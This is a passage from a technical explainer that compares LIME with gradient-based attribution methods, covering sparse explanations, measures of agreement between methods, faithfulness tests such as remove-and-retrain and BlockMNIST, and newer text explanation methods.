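Longer lists avoid this problem but take longer to read. For 100 posts with 150 distinct words each, a person would have to read 1,000 entries with K = 10 and 15,000 with no limit, and most of the extra weights would be tiny. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle and could differ between inputs, but they used a constant K and left other choices to future work.

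### When the gradient is sparser than LIME

For a language model, the gradient gives scores only to the tokens in the text, so absent words can't make the explanation longer. If LIME also keeps every token, as it does in ferret, either method can give the sparser explanation.

The gradient is sparser when a text contains redundant words, like "church" and "Christ" in the earlier example. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains "church", "Christ" or "Mary", and subtracts 0.2 if it contains "edu". With z equal to 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the output is

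f = 1 − (1 − z_church)(1 − z_Christ)(1 − z_Mary) − 0.2 × z_edu.

In a text with all four words, the gradient with respect to z is again zero for the three redundant religious words, so its only non-zero entry is −0.2 for "edu". For a long text and a very large kernel width, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give LIME weights of about 0.3 for each religious word and −0.2 for "edu". LIME therefore lists all four words, while the gradient lists only "edu", which counts against the prediction. Long texts that make their subject clear in many places could easily produce this pattern.

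### Training a network to have sparse gradients

Another way to shorten an explanation is to train the network so that fewer features affect its output. In 2017 Ross and colleagues suggested doing this with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the gradient entries. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO*, pursue the idea because local linear explanations can be complex when they depend on many features. The penalty added to the training loss has the form

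λ × Σ |∂f(x_n)/∂x_j|,

where the sum runs over all training inputs x_n and all features j.

Squaring the entries, as in Ross and colleagues' penalty on irrelevant features, has a different effect from the L1 penalty. Suppose the data alone would give two gradient entries the values 1.0 and 0.1, and training minimises the squared distance from these values plus a penalty of strength 0.3. The squared penalty shrinks both in the same proportion, to 0.77 and 0.077. The L1 penalty reduces them to 0.85 and 0, because it pulls equally hard on large and small entries and the pull is enough to remove the small one. In a real network, the entries depend on shared weights and can't move independently, so training will tend to push many of them close to zero without making them exactly zero.

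*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) compares several penalties meant to produce sparse networks, including L1 penalties on the network's weights, an L1 penalty on its gradients and a penalty based on the Gini index of its gradients, over 200 repetitions of the experiments. The L1 gradient penalty averages each feature's absolute gradient over all inputs, then adds up the averages. Adding up the absolute gradients for each input and then averaging would give the same total, so the penalty is the same for a network that uses the same five words in every post and one that uses a different five in each. A Gini penalty on the averages would favour the first network. That network's explanations would be easier to combine into an account of the whole model, but an explanation of a single post would be equally short for both.

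Adversarial training can also make explanations sparser. It trains a network on inputs that have been altered, within set limits, to make its errors as large as possible. For a linear score with coefficients w_j, changing every input by up to ε can lower the score of the correct class by at most

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_D|).

This is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, so a model that resists such changes needs a gradient with a small L1 norm. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) shows that for a class of one-layer networks, adversarial training produces sparse explanations under Integrated Gradients. They were significantly sparser than ordinary training with an L1 penalty could achieve. Deeper networks are harder to analyse, and researchers were still studying them in October 2026, when *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained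 Neural Networks* (2026) appeared. A saliency map is a picture that shades each pixel by its score.

Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network. For that case, Levine and colleagues proposed a sparsified SmoothGrad in 2019, which drops the smaller entries from the gradient for each noisy copy of the input before averaging the gradients. They wanted an explanation that small changes to the input could not alter much. Like a display cut-off, the method shortens the explanation without changing the network.

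A network trained for sparse gradients may also use more words than its gradients show. The rule about "church", "Christ" and "Mary" incurs no penalty on a text that contains all three, because their gradient entries are zero there. An L1 penalty could therefore encourage a network to rely on several interchangeable words, and a developer would have to delete them together to detect that reliance.

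## How much the two agree when agreement is measured

Ross and colleagues judged the agreement between gradients and LIME by looking at pictures. Five years later, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement over whole test sets and reported that explanation methods often disagree. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the later study also counts a feature that appears on only one method's list as a disagreement.

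### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. All but one said raw weights from different methods are not comparable. They usually looked at the top five to ten features instead. Most saw a disagreement if two methods gave different top features (21 people), gave a feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan decision.

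Four of the measures compare the k features with the largest absolute weights in each explanation. The other two compare how the explanations order any chosen set of features. One of these is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d_1² + … + d_n²) / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of features and d_j is the difference between feature j's ranks in the two explanations. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

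In this invented example, the two methods rank the same seven words highest in a long post, but each lists only its top five.

| Word | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| church | 1st, + | 1st, + |
| edu | 2nd, − | 3rd, − |
| friends | 3rd, + | 2nd, + |
| host | 4th, − | 6th, − |
| 13 | 5th, + | 7th, + |
| people | 6th, + | 4th, + |
| freedom | 7th, − | 5th, − |

The lists share "church", "edu" and "friends". With k = 5, the six measures are as follows.

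| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | listed features that are on both lists | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Rank agreement | the same, if the position also matches | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Sign agreement | the same, if the sign also matches | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, if position and sign both match | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the order of all seven words | 0.68 |
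| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of the seven words in the same order | 16/21 = 0.76 |

### Matching signs and low scores

Sign agreement is only 0.6 here, although no word has opposite signs in the two lists. The measure divides by k, so a word missing from one list lowers the score as much as a word with opposite signs. If the lists shared all five words but two of the words had opposite signs, the score would also be 0.6.

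Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement separates the two cases. The result is the share of shared features that have the same sign, which is 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Studies should report this share separately. Readers can often calculate it from the averages over a test set. If k is the same for every input, dividing average sign agreement by average feature agreement gives the share across all the shared features.

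Ross and colleagues' claim that the methods "never disagree" is about this share. Sign agreement on their newsgroup posts could still have been low by the 2022 measure, because the gradient also marked many words that LIME left out. Closely matching signs are therefore compatible with the "severe disagreements" that Krishna and colleagues report for text. But the two studies used different networks and texts, so the earlier result doesn't show that signs also matched in the later study.

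Explanations sometimes contradict each other. One interviewee described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

### The 2022 measurements

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four kinds of data:

- COMPAS, a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. The models predict whether the COMPAS software, which some US courts use, rated a defendant as likely to reoffend.
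- German Credit, a table of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each.
- AG News, a collection of 127,600 sentences from news articles on four topics.
- Photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which come with outlines of the objects in them.

The models trained on each tabular dataset were a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees. The gradient methods were not used on the two tree-based models. The text model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, and the image model was ResNet-18, a standard network.

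On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the first two methods agreed poorly with the last two. Han and colleagues derived the same split from theory. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, and Krishna and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of features.

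Scores on COMPAS were somewhat higher for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, partly because some agreement on these two is expected by chance. Two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random lists would share 3.6 on average, for a feature agreement of 0.71. Two random orderings would also agree on half of all pairs on average.

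Chance matters less on AG News, where k was 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Random lists would have a feature agreement of about 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. LIME agreed most with the other methods on both text and tabular data.

Rank agreement on AG News was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average at most about one of the 11 words was in the same position on both lists. This measure overstates the disagreement, because one different word can change the position of all the others. If one list has an extra word at the top and is otherwise identical, every shared word moves down one place, and rank agreement is zero even though the lists share ten of their 11 words. The rank correlation between LIME and the gradient methods, about 0.5, is a better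 description of how similar they are. The methods broadly agree on which words matter more, but a reader can't rely on the exact order.

LIME and the gradient methods were not compared on the photographs, because LIME scored whole segments and the gradient methods scored pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92. If k was the same for every photograph, about 97 per cent of the shared segments had the same sign. The segments follow the outlines of whole objects, so most photographs probably have few segments and leave little room for disagreement. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when every pixel was treated as a feature.

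*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, also found that two methods can agree on which features are important but not on their order. It compared LIME with SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, using rankings averaged over many predictions. The two shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's first feature was eleventh for SHAP. Their Kendall correlation, the share of pairs of features in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.43, so about 71 per cent of the pairs were in the same order.

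### How practitioners choose between explanations

In the interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements between them. Krishna and colleagues ran an online study to find out how people resolve these disagreements. They report 24 participants in the introduction but 25 in the section that describes the study, 13 from universities and 12 from companies.

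Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network's predictions. In 68 per cent of answers, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. These pairs were unusually good matches. According to an appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation in the dataset.

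When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", which they did in 38 per cent of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, but gradient times input in only 7 per cent of those involving it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. In a further 23 per cent, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

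Few of these reasons concern whether the chosen explanation was right about the network. Choosing by intuition is the riskiest if the purpose is to find spurious associations, since a faithful explanation that reveals one will look odd. The participants described similar practices in their daily work. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements there, seven followed personal rules such as using a favourite method, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how faithful the explanations were.

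### LIME's agreement with itself

The random variation between LIME's runs limits how well a single run can match any other method.

If LIME's rankings from many runs have an average correlation of r with each other, no fixed ranking can have an average correlation above √r with them. Each run's ranks can be written as a vector, centred on zero and scaled to length 1, so that the correlation between two runs is the dot product of their vectors. The fixed ranking that matches the runs best would point in the direction of their average vector. Its average correlation with the runs would be the length of that average, which approaches √r as the number of runs grows.

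Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, ran LIME with five random seeds on a neural network that predicts whether a visitor to an online shop will buy something. For one visit close to the decision boundary, the average correlation between runs was 0.785. Agreement with a single LIME run on that prediction is therefore limited to about 0.89, even for a method that finds exactly what LIME would find with unlimited perturbed copies of the input. Depending on the seed, LIME's correlation with one fixed ranking from a different model ranged from 0.46 to 0.66.

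By the same reasoning, noise is probably not the main cause of the disagreement on AG News. If noise alone kept LIME's correlations with other methods between 0.4 and 0.6, repeated runs of LIME would correlate with each other at only 0.16 to 0.36. Such low values are unlikely, because Krishna and colleagues found that using more than 500 copies per text hardly changed LIME's weights.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's weights for text settle near fixed values if the number of copies is large enough, but the number their proof requires is far larger than LIME needs in practice. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the vocabulary of a post multiplies it by 512. It also contains the factor e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. This factor is about 10^69 at the default width of 0.25. In their test on a Yelp review, the default 5,000 copies were enough.

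An ordinary standard error is more useful. If the surrogate's predictions are typically off by about 0.1, each weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.004 at the package's default text settings. A word with a weight of 0.14 will then practically never change sign, but two words with true weights of 0.010 and 0.008 would come out in the wrong order in more than a third of runs. Noise of this size affects the lower part of a list much more than the top, and it affects ranks more than signs.

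For photographs, *GLIME* reports much less stable explanations. It compares the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from ten seeds on each of 100 photographs. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 copies, the number of superpixels on both of two lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged about 0.4, which corresponds to about 11 shared superpixels out of 20.

However, this result depends on the distance measure used to weight the copies. The experiments used Euclidean distance, while the LIME package uses cosine distance for images by default. With Euclidean distance and 20 superpixels, a copy with half of them switched off gets a weight of about 10^−70, so hardly any copies influence the fit. With cosine distance, the same copy gets a weight of about 0.5.

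The remedy in *GLIME* is to draw copies in proportion to their weights and then count them all equally. At a width of 5, it makes nearly the same copies as ordinary LIME and weights them almost equally, which is closer to the package's default behaviour. With 1,024 copies, the overlap was 0.66, or about 16 of 20 superpixels.

The remedy looked most stable at a width of 0.25, where the overlap was 0.95 with only 128 copies. But the paper's formula gives each superpixel a 0.9999999 probability of staying on at that width, so nearly every copy would be the untouched photograph. The explanations may have been stable only because there was almost no variation to fit.

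### A correlation of 0.997

Lumadjeng and colleagues also report an almost perfect match between LIME and a gradient method. The model was their own classifier for the shopping data, which multiplies powers of the features together:

z = α × x_1^β_1 × x_2^β_2 × …

The derivative of z with respect to the logarithm of each feature is the same as gradient times input. Over 200 visits, its mean rank correlation with LIME was 0.997, and the two methods gave all the major features the same sign.

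This is a much easier test than a neural network would be. For this model, gradient times input equals β_j × z, and z is always positive, so the features have the same order and signs at every visit, and LIME had to recover the same ranking 200 times.

Measured agreement also depends on how the features are ranked. Lumadjeng and colleagues print the weights for two of the visits, and both methods put the features in the same order from most positive to most negative. When the features are ranked by absolute weight, as in the top-k measures, the rank correlation is only 0.71 for each visit. The top three features for gradient times input are the ratio of page value to exit rate, a shopping-intensity measure, and page value. LIME's top three are the same ratio, exit rate, and the number of account pages viewed. The lists share only the ratio, so feature agreement at k = 3 is 0.33, although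 every sign matches.

### Measurements on language models

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared LIME with a version of Integrated Gradients on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations of each answer. Both methods scored how much each input token contributed to the answer and to each explanation. Admoni and colleagues then ranked the five explanations by how closely their token scores matched the answer's.

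Across 10,880 questions from one dataset, LIME and Integrated Gradients gave the same top explanation about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. This is what chance would give, although Admoni and colleagues call it moderate agreement. Two random rankings of five items have the same first item one time in five, and their top threes overlap by 60 per cent on average.

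The two methods also gave different results for how closely the explanations matched the answers overall. For the larger model on these questions, the mean rank correlation between an answer's scores and an explanation's scores was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. When Admoni and colleagues trained models to raise this correlation under one method, the gains mostly did not carry over to the other.

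These results compare rankings of whole explanations, so they don't directly measure how often the two methods highlight the same tokens. LIME also used only 500 copies per text, so noise could have hidden some agreement. The results still show that a conclusion about a language model can depend entirely on which method the researcher chose.

Some researchers ask a language model to score the features itself. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests this on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. It compares the features a model scored highly with those it changed when asked for an edit that would reverse its decision. The overlap was low for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, and higher for Claude-4.6. Claude described a procedure like LIME but added that it had not run the full algorithm, so such scores are no substitute for a LIME explanation.

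### Training a network so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to reduce disagreement by changing the network. Their training loss has the form

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement,

where the disagreement falls as the correlation between two explanations of the same input rises. They combined Spearman's correlation with the ordinary correlation between the raw weights. Training requires explanations that software can differentiate, so they used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

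On a Californian housing dataset with seven features, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent on new data. Agreement also rose between methods that were not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it went from 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, to 79 per cent. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

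A network could in principle achieve this by making its explanations uninformative. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding columns of random numbers to the data. A good explanation should ignore those columns. On electricity price data, LIME ranked at least one random column among the five most important features for 11.8 per cent of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1 per cent to below 1 per cent.

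Consensus training also made the networks more linear, but networks made similarly linear by a penalty on large weights showed almost no improvement in agreement. This makes sense, because the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank the features differently even for an exactly linear model. Their rankings match more often when the coefficients differ greatly in size, since multiplying the coefficients by the input values then rarely changes which feature comes first. Consensus training may work partly by pushing networks towards a few dominant features, though Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this.

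Because consensus training produces a different network, the agreement between its explanations can't settle which explanation of the original network was right.

### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Agreement means little when two methods compute nearly the same thing. SmoothGrad and LIME with Gaussian noise give the same explanation if they use enough noisy copies of the input, so a match between them only confirms that both programs ran properly. A match between the plain gradient and ordinary LIME is more informative, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input while LIME describes the effect of deleting parts of it. Such a match suggests that the network responds similarly to both near that input, and that the choice of method matters less there.

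Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. *GLIME* notes that an explanation with a black image as its reference may fail to highlight important black pixels. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the reference, which is zero for a black pixel, and LIME replaces the pixel with black, which leaves it unchanged. Both methods would omit the pixel even if it were important, so their agreement would be misleading.

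Disagreement need not mean that either explanation is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same kind of altered copies of the input, and the same rule for what the model outputs when features are missing. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. The plain gradient and KernelSHAP don't share all three, so agreement between them would be surprising.

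*GRANITE* (2026) gives the example of a model in which the feature x_4 has a linear effect, 2x_4. A method that replaces missing values while ignoring the other features recovers that straight line. A method that accounts for the correlation between x_4 and another feature, x_3, gives a curve, because x_4 also carries information about x_3. Both describe the model correctly. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the data where such explanations agree, so that users know where the choice of method matters.

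For the same reason, a majority vote among methods is a poor way to settle a disagreement. On a linear model, the five methods in Han and colleagues' framework that multiply by the input would always be the majority, although the other three are equally correct.

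## Which explanation is more faithful to the network

Ross and colleagues write that input gradients "literally describe the model's decision boundary", though they add that gradients don't suit every use. A gradient comes straight from the network's equations, with no surrogate that could fit badly. But it is exact only for changes too small to alter a prediction noticeably, and readers usually care about larger changes, such as deleting a word.

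A gradient can be quite misleading about those. Take the function

f(x) = 2x + 0.001 × sin(5000x).

The function 2x + 0.001 × sin(5000x) never differs from the line 2x by more than 0.001, but its derivative, 2 + 5 × cos(5000x), varies between −3 and 7. Where the derivative is −3, the gradient implies that increasing x lowers the output. This is true for an increase of 0.0001, but an increase of 0.1 raises the output by about 0.2. A line fitted to perturbed copies of the input spread over that larger range, as in LIME, would have a slope close to 2.

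Neural networks are rarely this extreme, but the ordinary curve of the probability has a similar but milder effect. In the earlier logistic model, the post with a probability of 0.9975 had a gradient times input of 0.004 for "church". Setting the word's score to zero would lower the probability by 0.012, about three times as much.

LIME, by contrast, measures the network's response to large input changes directly, but it summarises thousands of these responses with one straight line, which may describe none of them well. Neither method's design guarantees a faithful answer to every question a reader might ask about the network, so researchers have to test both.

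### Recovering features that a model is known to use

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words in any review, then counted how many of those words each explanation method found. LIME listed ten words per review and found, on average, over 90 per cent of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

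LIME easily beat a gradient baseline, but that baseline did not use the model's own gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues first approximated the whole classifier with Parzen windows, which estimate a function by averaging over nearby data points, and then differentiated the approximation. They attribute the baseline's poor score to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many inputs.

The true gradient would have scored very differently. For a logistic regression, it is non-zero for exactly the words with a non-zero coefficient. If the tester considered only words in the review, the ten largest entries would include every word the model used, and the gradient would score 100 per cent. For a decision tree, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it would identify none of the words the tree used. The experiment is good evidence that LIME works on these small models, but it can't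 show whether LIME or the gradient is more faithful to a neural network.

The score is also lenient because it does not penalize wrong entries. If a model used four words in a review, LIME could list those four along with six irrelevant ones and still get a perfect score.

In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features, and checked whether a simulated user could tell this from the explanation. LIME did best for all four types of classifier they tried, none of which was a neural network. The test removes features from the input, as LIME does to make the copies it learns from.

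### Zeroing features or adding noise

Han and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the kind of test. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from facts about a country. They then altered either the features that each explanation ranked highest, which should change the prediction a lot, or those it ranked lowest, which should barely change it. In one version of the test they set these features to zero, and in the other they added a little Gaussian noise to them.

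LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when features were set to zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. The pattern was the same with other models and with data on credit applications.

A linear model with two features can reproduce this. Let f = 2x_1 + x_2, with input x_1 = 0.1 and x_2 = 0.9.

| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
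| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Change in output when the feature goes to zero | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Typical change from noise of size 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The gradient ranks x_1 first and does better on the noise test, while gradient times input, which LIME resembles on a linear model, ranks x_2 first and does better on the zeroing test. Both describe the model correctly, so a tester who runs only one of these tests will wrongly call one of them unfaithful.

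Han and colleagues rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1, so setting a feature to zero gave the country that column's lowest value in the data, not a missing value.

### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove a general result, which they call a no free lunch theorem after similar results in learning theory. Let f be the model and G the set of simple models allowed as explanations, such as all linear functions. Let d(f, G) be the largest error that the best member of G makes anywhere in the input space:

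d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over x of error(f, g, x)].

By the theorem, if an explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of the input, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

Let x_adv be the input where g* has its largest error. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to x_adv, so the largest error on it is the largest error g* makes anywhere. That error is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any member of G achieves.

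For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, and explain it at x = 0.5. The gradient gives the line x − 0.25, whose error is (x − 0.5)². This error is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of the input, but reaches 0.25 at either end of the range. The best single line for the whole range is x − 0.125, whose largest error is 0.125, so d(f, G) = 0.125. The gradient line's largest error is greater than this, as follows from the theorem.

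The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood can extend across the whole input space, so the result doesn't show that a good local explanation fails anywhere near the input. It also places no limit on faithfulness when f is linear, because d(f, G) is then zero. It is useful in practice as a warning that "most faithful" means little until someone has specified which changes to the input count.

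Which explanation is more faithful for a newsgroup post depends on the question. LIME or a direct deletion test is appropriate for checking whether the network would still choose the Christian group without the word "church". Predicting how the output would respond to a slightly higher TF-IDF score requires the gradient. However, LIME can fail even on a test that should suit it. With Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues removed whole columns, and LIME still missed them.

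Han and colleagues also criticize LIME's own measure of fit. As far as they know, LIME software doesn't set aside any altered copies to check the surrogate, so the surrogate can overfit when there are few copies. Computing the R² on fresh copies would be a fairer test.

### BlockMNIST and the features of other images

People who read a gradient picture usually assume that the network relied on the brightest pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, both on photographs and on images where they knew which pixels mattered.

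For photographs, they adapted a procedure called remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. Blanking out pixels produces images unlike any that the network has seen, so it may give a wrong answer because the image is strange and not because it lacks information. Remove-and-retrain avoids this by training a new network on the altered images. Shah and colleagues trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on images that kept only those with the smallest. Their score is

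accuracy with the top k per cent of pixels − accuracy with the bottom k per cent.

A positive score means that the gradient ranks useful pixels higher. The score was positive for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but for simple networks trained on pictures of clothing it was mostly no better than a random ranking's. For ResNet image networks on two collections of everyday photographs, the score was negative whenever k was below 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

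This is indirect evidence about faithfulness. It shows which pixels a new network can learn from, and the original network may have used others. The pattern of blanked pixels could also reveal the class, since it depends on the first network's prediction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't be conclusive unless we know which features the network learned, so they built a dataset called BlockMNIST.

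Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is in the top block in half the images and the bottom block in the rest. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the patch changed almost no predictions. The networks therefore relied on the digit, but their gradients highlighted both blocks.

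Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They tested this by putting the digit in the top block of every image. The gradients of networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and little of the patch.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. The input has d blocks, and the signal is in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a solution with the widest possible margin between the classes can have a gradient that is equally large on all d/2 blocks where the signal could be and zero on the others. If training converges, it leads to a solution with this margin.

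Suppose an input has ten numbers, where one of the first five is +1 or −1 depending on the class and the rest are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained on this data also gave the five positions equal weight.

The gradient describes that function correctly, because putting a number in an empty position would change the output, just as adding "service" to a post would change the newsgroup prediction. But it is a poor guide to which part of this input the network used. Gradient times input identifies that part correctly here, since it is zero for the empty positions. It would not fully solve the problem in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block contains lines as well as black pixels.

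Shah and colleagues did not test LIME, but it would probably give the patch little weight, because blanking the patch hardly ever changed a prediction. This experiment therefore favours deletion methods for finding what a network used in a particular image. But plain gradients did better in other experiments that Shah and colleagues cite. When researchers randomised the network or its training labels, plain gradients changed as they should, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave much the same pictures as before.

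Adversarial training largely removed the leakage. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit, and their scores on the photographs were also positive. How faithful a gradient looks therefore depends on the network's training as well as on the method.

### How sparsity changes a test score

An explanation can also score better on a test because of its form, such as the number of words it lists. In the earlier example, sixty words in a post each add 0.01 to the probability. Deleting the ten words on a LIME list lowers the probability by 0.1, while deleting all sixty words on a longer gradient list lowers it by 0.6. Every word on both lists matters equally, so the difference comes from the lists' lengths. A fair test would delete the same number of words for each method.

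Equal numbers don't remove the problem for images, because it also matters how the important pixels are arranged. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, demonstrated this by blurring the pictures that gradient methods produce. They used 5,000 photographs and four tests. One of them, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object, and blurring hardly affected its results. The other three work by altering the photograph:

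- Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels, most important first. A high average prediction score is good.
- Deletion starts from the photograph and removes pixels, most important first. A low average prediction score is good.
- Average drop multiplies the photograph by the explanation and measures the percentage fall in the prediction score. A small fall is good.

The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a large image network. Grad-CAM and RISE are methods that highlight broad regions instead of scattered pixels.

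| Explanation | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.237 | 0.062 | 97% |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.377 | 0.131 | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.168 | 0.104 | 97% |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.400 | 0.106 | 74% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.165 | 15% |
| RISE | 0.499 | 0.132 | 14% |

Blurring adds no information about the network, yet it more than doubled SmoothGrad's insertion score and took Integrated Gradients from the best deletion score in the table to one of the worst. Image networks respond to connected patches, so a few hundred scattered pixels on a blank background have little effect on the prediction, even though removing the same pixels from the photograph can disrupt it badly.

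Vandersmissen and Oramas didn't include LIME. LIME's superpixels are connected patches, so the insertion test would probably be biased towards it over a raw gradient, and the deletion test might be biased towards the gradient. Occlusion also hides patches but scored only 0.255 on insertion, so coarse methods don't always do well. Anyone comparing LIME with gradients on images should at least sum the gradient scores within the same superpixels and report the results of both tests.

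### Newer methods for text

Deleting words from a sentence can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so deletion tests on language models have the same problem as tests that blank out pixels. Researchers have tried to avoid this by changing how they perturb the text.

In *MASE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) leave the words in place but multiply each word's embedding by a random number close to 1, then fit a linear model to the outputs. As the noise shrinks, a word's weight approaches gradient times input, summed over the dimensions of its embedding. They prove that their method is optimal on infidelity, a measure that compares the output changes predicted by an explanation with the actual changes under a chosen kind of perturbation. This is limited evidence of faithfulness, because a method fitted to one kind of perturbation should do well when tested on the same kind. The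 scaled embeddings also don't correspond to real words (no word has an embedding 0.9 times that of "bad", for example), so the result may not carry over to deleting or replacing a word.

Mihaila and colleagues compare LIME-LLM, the version of LIME that fills gaps with words written by a language model, with other methods by how highly each ranks the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. They describe the resulting gains as "fidelity", but these scores measure plausibility. They report no separate test of faithfulness, such as whether changing the top-ranked words changes the classifier's output.

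They used 50 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews, toxic posts and ungrammatical sentences. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |

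LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients is small and depends on which language model fills the gaps. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM falls behind on two of the three datasets. On a second measure, which gives more weight to precision at the top of the ranking, Integrated Gradients is ahead on film reviews and slightly ahead on toxic posts even when Claude fills the gaps. The classifier is the same in every case, so some of LIME-LLM's agreement with people may come from which words the language model treats as important.

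The scores for ordinary LIME are suspiciously low. A method with no signal would score about 0.5, so Mihaila and colleagues' suggestion that broken sentences give no signal about grammar doesn't explain a score of 0.255. A score that far below chance means LIME tended to put the marked words last. Reading its weights for the wrong class would have this effect, since it reverses every sign. All the ungrammatical sentences came from one class. The film reviews were evenly split between two, so the same mistake would roughly cancel out there and give a score near 0.5. The published results can't confirm this explanation, but the reported improvements of 34 to 135 per cent over LIME need checking before anyone relies on them.

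### What an explanation rules out

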